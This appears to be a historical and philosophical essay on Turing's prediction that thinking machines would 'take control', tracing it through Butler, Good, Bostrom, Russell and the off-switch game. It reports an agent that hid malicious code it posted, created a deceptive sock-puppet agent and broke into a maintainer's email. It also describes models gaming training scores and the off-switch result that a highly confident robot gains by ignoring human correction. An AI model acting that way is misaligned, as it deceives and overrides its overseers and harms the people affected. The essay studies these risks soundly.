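Turing used this point against Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing agreed that this described how people were using computers. A mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance, like a military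 operation, and wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen.

Turing thought it was false that a machine can do *only* what we know how to order, though readers of Lovelace are tempted to add that "only" to her statement. He said that a machine does only what we order, but that we may give the orders without knowing their consequences. He compared this to sowing a seed: "The plant comes up whether one understands or not." If a program did something interesting that its author had not foreseen, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated it.

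In his 1950 paper, Turing also replied from his own experience that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his calculations in a hurry and took risks. He blamed the view that machines cannot surprise us on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had also set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its next output from the earlier ones.

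But being unpredictable doesn't show that a machine has ideas, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. A defender of Lovelace will want worthwhile surprises, and Turing's answer was mainly an analogy. He suggested that an idea entering most minds is like a neutron entering an atomic pile below the critical size, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. If each idea leads on average to half of another, one idea produces two in total, including the first. If each leads to nine-tenths of another, the total is ten. If each leads to more than one other, the chain can keep growing, and in a few human minds a single idea does grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could do the same, and admitted that the analogy was not a convincing argument.

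The weaker point, which is enough for the question of control, is that someone who has written every line of a learning program may still not know what the machine will do after it has learnt.

### From better thinking to control

At the end of *A Heretical Theory*, Turing assumes for the sake of argument that thinking machines are possible and asks what would follow. His reasoning takes up only a few sentences in Copeland's edition and amounts to this:

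1. People can build machines that learn and think.
2. Once they do, the machines will soon "outstrip our feeble powers".
3. The machines will not die.
4. They will be able to talk to one another "to sharpen their wits".
5. People should therefore expect that the machines will sooner or later "take control".

He adds that they would do so in the way that Samuel Butler describes in his novel *Erewhon*.

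The third and fourth steps mainly support the second. When a human expert dies, most of her skill is lost, and her successor has to start from the beginning. Turing's machine keeps a record of everything it has done, and the mechanic can restore it to an earlier state after a breakdown. Machines that talk to each other could also learn faster than a human could teach them. Turing estimated in 1950 that the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. If a machine could learn a thousand times faster than a person, it could complete a twenty-year education in about a week, but not if it had to wait for a human schoolmaster to type. Turing did not make this calculation, and he regarded the extra speed as a margin to cover inefficiencies.

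Go, one of the games he chose for his machine, has since provided some evidence for the fourth step. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learnt Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and where no such rules exist, machines that learn from one another might equally reinforce one another's mistakes.

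Turing expected great opposition to such machines, including from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do in "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say" and in keeping their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. The quoted clause was added to the typescript by hand, and Copeland includes it, but a 1996 printing in the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* does not. It implies that people would already have trouble following the machines, in addition to trying to keep up with them. People who cannot follow a machine's reasoning can accept or refuse its advice but can hardly check it.

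### The power switch, the pig and the rat

Turing was more guarded in the May broadcast. Towards the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he turns to people who oppose the idea of a thinking machine only because they dislike it. Such a machine might think more intelligently than we do, he says, "and then where should we be?" He adds that even if we could keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He does not say whether turning off the power would work.

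Turing then compares the machines to pigs and rats, which might also supersede us one day. Hardly anyone disputes that this could happen in theory, but nobody worries about it, because pigs and rats have not become much more intelligent in the long time we have lived with them. If they ever overtake us, it will not be for several million years. Turing calls the danger from machines "remote but not astronomically remote" and says that if it comes at all, it will almost certainly come within the next millennium.

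The millennium is an outer limit, and Turing may have expected the danger much sooner. In the same talk he thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. If machines then outstripped people quickly, as he says in *A Heretical Theory*, the danger would arrive in the twenty-first century. His expectation that machines will take control assumes that people succeed in building thinking machines. In May he left open whether they would, so his phrase "if it comes at all" is consistent with that expectation.

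### What control means in *Erewhon*

The argument is weakest in its last step, from intelligence to control. Intelligence alone does not give anyone the wish to rule or the means to do it, and Turing's machine has no hands and only plays games. The pleasure key might give it something like a motive, since a machine that repeats whatever has brought it pleasure could learn to keep the schoolmaster away from the pain key. But Turing never connects the keys with taking control, and he doesn't explain how the machines would get power over anything outside the games.

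Turing's reference to Butler helps explain why he expected machines to take control. Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a country whose people have destroyed their machines. Butler recalled in a preface that the first part he wrote was an article, "Darwin among the Machines", which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published on 13 June 1863. Turing listed the novel's three chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, though he gave the wrong date for the novel.

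In those chapters the traveller translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the country to act. Its author fears machines because of "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", while animals and plants advance slowly. Turing makes the same point in his comparison with the pig and the rat. The author doubts that it will ever be safe to put much trust in "the moral sense of any machine", though some people expect man's moral influence to keep the machines in order. He admits that existing machines are harmless in themselves, but he wants to destroy the most advanced ones while people still can.

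The next chapter of the novel explains how machines come to rule without a revolt. The author says that many people already spend their whole lives tending machines, and that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if every machine and tool disappeared at once. He concludes that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". Control in this sense means that people can no longer live without the machines. The machines need no ambition to gain it, because people, for their own benefit, keep improving them and give them the means of control.

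This is probably the best way to understand Turing's last step, and it fits a lecture he gave to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He divided the people who would work with a computer into masters, who plan its instructions, and servants, who feed it cards. He said the computer would in time take over the functions of both.

People can depend on something that does not control them, as they depend on wheat and rice to keep from starving. Dependence makes it hard to refuse, but control also requires something that can make decisions, as a thinking machine could and Butler's steam engines could not. Turing's argument becomes much stronger if people come to rely on machines for judgement, cannot check that judgement and cannot manage without it. Each of these conditions depends partly on what people choose to hand over, and Turing drew his conclusion without addressing those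 choices. In Butler's novel, the people of Erewhon chose to stop, and after a civil war they destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

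## Did Turing mean it as a warning, and how have AI risk writers used it?

Turing never suggested destroying the machines, as the people of Erewhon did, and he proposed no law, limit or safety rule. This is one reason readers still disagree about how seriously he meant his remark about machines taking control. But he had been making similar remarks since 1947, often as jokes, so this one was not a passing thought.

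### Masters, monks and sonnets

In October 1946 Lord Mountbatten, a wartime commander, told a meeting of radio engineers that scientists might soon build an "electronic brain". Newspapers imagined such machines turning people into "degenerate serfs". Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and Turing's director at the National Physical Laboratory, tried to calm the public by writing to *The Times* that the new machines would "in no way replace thought" and would even increase the need for it (Gonçalves, 2023, *Irony with a Point*).

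Turing contradicted him three months later, in his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He said that the "masters" who planned a computer's work were likely to lose their jobs to it, because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions that let the machine carry it out. The masters might refuse to let this happen and, according to the text that Copeland prints, surround their work with mystery and make excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish". Turing called this reaction by experts protecting their jobs "a very real danger".

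Turing's 1948 report, which Darwin dismissed as a "schoolboy's essay", begins with reasons people refuse to believe in intelligent machines. One is that they are unwilling to admit mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing thought intellectuals felt this as much as anyone, since "they have more to lose". He wrote that even people who accepted the possibility agreed it would be very disagreeable, much like being overtaken by another species. Another reason is the religious belief that building such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence".

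Turing called both objections purely emotional and said they did not really need refuting. But he added that as far as such arguments influence us, "we are bound to be left feeling rather uneasy about the whole project". Gonçalves quotes the dismissal but leaves out the next sentence, where Turing admits this unease.

In June 1949, the day after *The Times* reported Jefferson's lecture on the limits of machines, Turing told the newspaper that he did not see why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He would not rule out sonnets, though he joked that a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine". The *British Medical Journal* supposed that he was not being entirely serious. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, was more alarmed and urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme.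 He mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people had guarded against hostile machines. Turing cited the novel himself two years later, after Trethowan had used it against him in print.

In his 1950 paper, Turing described the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He said this was too insubstantial to need refuting and that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in "the transmigration of souls". He was joking, but his point was sound, because the dreadfulness of an outcome is no evidence that it cannot happen. He did not argue that the outcome would be harmless, though, so his reply does not answer someone who believes that machines will think and dreads it.

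### Joke, satire or warning?

Copeland wrote in 2004 that Turing's vision of computers taking control had become hackneyed: "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." In the next sentence, which begins with "Nevertheless", he credits Turing with a profound grasp of the universal machine's potential at a time when the only computers were tiny. Gonçalves quotes the comic-strip remark and suggests that Copeland reads Turing's warning as childish comedy, but Copeland was judging the imagery and does not say that Turing was joking.

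Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, reads Turing's remarks as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge". Several details fit this reading: the newspapers had given Turing plenty of panic to mock, Butler's novel is a satire, and the comparison with the pig and the rat is funny. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) goes further, presenting Turing as a voice of sanity who mocked optimists and pessimists alike and thought the prospect of machines taking control "remote".

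Both pieces rely on the remark about the pig and the rat, and both omit what Turing said a few sentences later: "But this new danger is much closer." He mentioned the animals only as a contrast. Oxford University Press also quotes "remote" without "but not astronomically remote". It treats the mention of *Erewhon* as a sign that the remark about the pig and the rat was ironic, although Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in a different talk. The broadcast was witty, but these quotations do not show that Turing thought the danger unreal.

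Gonçalves argues that Turing was satirizing intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. In his reading, Turing hoped that machines would eventually surpass these intellectuals and turn them into ordinary people. Individuals, rather than companies or states, would own and teach the machines, and power would spread more evenly through society.

There is good evidence that intellectuals were Turing's target, since he teased them in 1947, 1948, 1950 and 1951 about their fear of being replaced. His friend Denis Williams also remembered that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". The evidence that Turing expected machines to spread power to ordinary people is much thinner. It includes a joke Newman remembered, that proud owners would one day repeat the funny things their machines had said that morning. In the May broadcast, Turing expected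 the whole species to feel humbled, not just a few professors. Ordinary people would also not gain power if machines took control.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 2007 that "Turing was his own Mary Shelley". Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a scientist who makes a living creature and is horrified by it. In McDermott's view, Turing was both the inventor and the author who saw where the invention might lead. Gonçalves, who quotes the line, answers that Turing's remarks have little of the despair found in such stories. That is true, but Turing could have been describing a danger without despairing about it.

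The plainest evidence that Turing meant a warning is that in the May broadcast he twice called the prospect a "danger" and said that it "can give us anxiety". He probably believed in the danger and also enjoyed teasing those who feared it mainly for their own sake. But people who give a warning usually ask others to act on it, and Turing asked them to carry on with the research. He ended his 1950 paper by hoping that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and by discussing whether to start with chess or with spoken English. In the broadcast he recommended restraint only about appearance, hoping that nobody would put great effort into giving machines human bodies, which he thought would be unpleasant in the way that artificial flowers are.

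Turing's tone is evidence of what he believed, but not of whether he was right. Readers do not need to know whether he was joking to test his claims that machines learn faster than people, keep knowledge that would die with a human expert, and develop in ways their teachers do not understand. However serious he was, the step from machines thinking better than people to machines taking control needs more argument than he gave it.

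### What later writers took from him

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, worked with Turing at Bletchley Park. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

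Good's idea that machines could design their own successors fills a gap in Turing's account, in which machines improve by learning and by talking to one another. Turing had come close to the idea in 1947, when he imagined a machine whose instructions changed "out of all recognition" while it went on doing useful work. But an explosion requires each improvement to lead to another at least as large, or nearly as large for a long time. If each improvement is only half as large as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first.

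Good and Turing worked together, but that does not show that Good took the idea from Turing. Good was also not the first to raise the worry. A sceptical essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, traces the fear of ultra-intelligent machines to Good in the 1960s and mentions Turing only as his colleague. Turing gave his talks more than a decade earlier, and Butler's article appeared almost ninety years before Turing's talks.

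The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), takes the idea of the child machine from Turing's 1950 paper. He contrasts it with what he calls a seed AI, a program that can improve its own design as well as learn. The 1951 talks matter more to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. He calls this the gorilla problem, because the future of gorillas now depends on a more intelligent species, and he asks readers to imagine themselves in the gorillas' position. Turing had also used an animal comparison, asking his listeners to imagine the pig or the rat overtaking them.

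Journalists have also used the line about control. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* ends Turing's sentence at "take control", leaving out the mention of *Erewhon*, the only clue to what he meant by control. The article also quotes the last line of the 1950 paper, that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs to be done. In the paper, that line follows Turing's advice on how to start teaching machines, and the work that needs to be done is building them. Placed after a warning about AI, it sounds like a call for precautions.

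### Turning off the power

The only means of control Turing mentioned was turning off the power. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, uses mathematics to study whether a machine would let people do this. The paper opens with a quotation from the May broadcast that includes Turing's remarks about switching off the power, the humbling of our species and anxiety. It omits his comparison with pigs and rats and his timescale of a millennium, so readers can't tell from the quotation that he thought the danger remote.

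In their model, a robot is considering an action worth U to the person it serves. U is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. The robot wants what is best for the person but does not know U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, written E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by telling the person what it plans to do and leaving the switch within reach. A person who judges correctly will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if it is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average after every harmful case has been replaced by 0.

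Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. If the person never errs, the robot has a reason of its own to leave the switch alone, because deferring is never worse than the other options. If U is the action's value, max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0.

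That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain, because the person is then less likely to tell it anything new. It also weakens if the person makes mistakes, blocking good actions and permitting bad ones. The table keeps the same two values of U and varies the robot's confidence. In the last column, the person judges wrongly one time in four.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer, person always right | Defer, person wrong 1 time in 4 |
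|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

The robot should still defer to the fallible person if it is 60 per cent confident, but at 90 per cent it does better to ignore the person and act. This is fine if its confidence is justified. But a robot that is 99 per cent confident when the evidence supports only 60 per cent will act at once and lose 2 on average, whereas deferring would have gained 2.5.

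This solution is weaker in Turing's scenario, where machines think better than people. A person's judgement will then often be worse than the machine's, and a machine with this information has less reason to defer. The model also assumes that the robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. A robot with a fixed goal of its own, such as fetching coffee in Russell's example, has no such reason to leave the switch alone, because being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal.

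A case from 2026 shows a machine treating a person in roughly this way. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an account by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. During a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on a public site to complete a task. When the software's maintainer objected, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent treated the objection as an obstacle, whereas a robot in the off-switch game would have taken it as evidence that the action was harmful. Nobody in the account tried to turn the agent off, so the case shows how a machine may respond to human resistance, but not that it would resist being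 turned off.

Turing's nephew Sir John doubts that people could stop a machine trying to escape. He told Information Age that computers now run on distributed networks, so a machine able to copy itself around the world could not be stopped by switching off one computer. By contrast, Turing's 1951 machine filled a laboratory in Manchester, and anyone there could have cut its power.

### A millennium or three years

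Turing's outer limit for the danger was the next millennium, but Christiano thinks it is much nearer. Giving the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and meaningful risks even within six to twelve months. He put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI had about a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which a takeover might not always involve, but his timescale is still far longer than Christiano's.

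According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Unlike the 10 per cent figure, this is a forecast of what machines could do rather than what they will do. Both figures are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

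Christiano is much clearer than Turing about what control means. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. People could not stop the machines at all in this version, whereas in Butler's they still could, though with terrible consequences.

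He and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, also supply a motive that Turing left out. They told the Toronto audience that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Turing's schoolmaster had the same problem, because the machine learns whatever makes him press the pleasure key. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

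### Turing as an authority

A sceptic can fairly object that Turing's name adds nothing to arguments about AI risk. He never saw a modern language model, he wrote only a few sentences about machines taking control, and he thought the evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Oxford University Press adds that people who now fear AI resemble the people Turing joked about, and that planning for a machine takeover is like worrying that astronauts will bring back diseases from distant solar systems.

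The first part of the objection is right. A good argument that machines are dangerous would be just as good from someone unknown, and writers who quote Turing's "take control" as though it settled the matter are relying on his fame. The quotation is properly used as historical evidence, because it disproves the idea that AI companies or film-makers invented the worry.

But the objection applies equally to using Turing for reassurance, as Oxford University Press does in its 2018 piece. The piece cites his word "remote" and his estimate that a machine would take at least 100 years to pass his test, and concludes that there is "no reason to doubt his predictions" given AI's progress up to then. Language models passed the five-minute game within eight years. The comparison with space travel depended on AI being equally far from its goal, which is no longer true in 2026.
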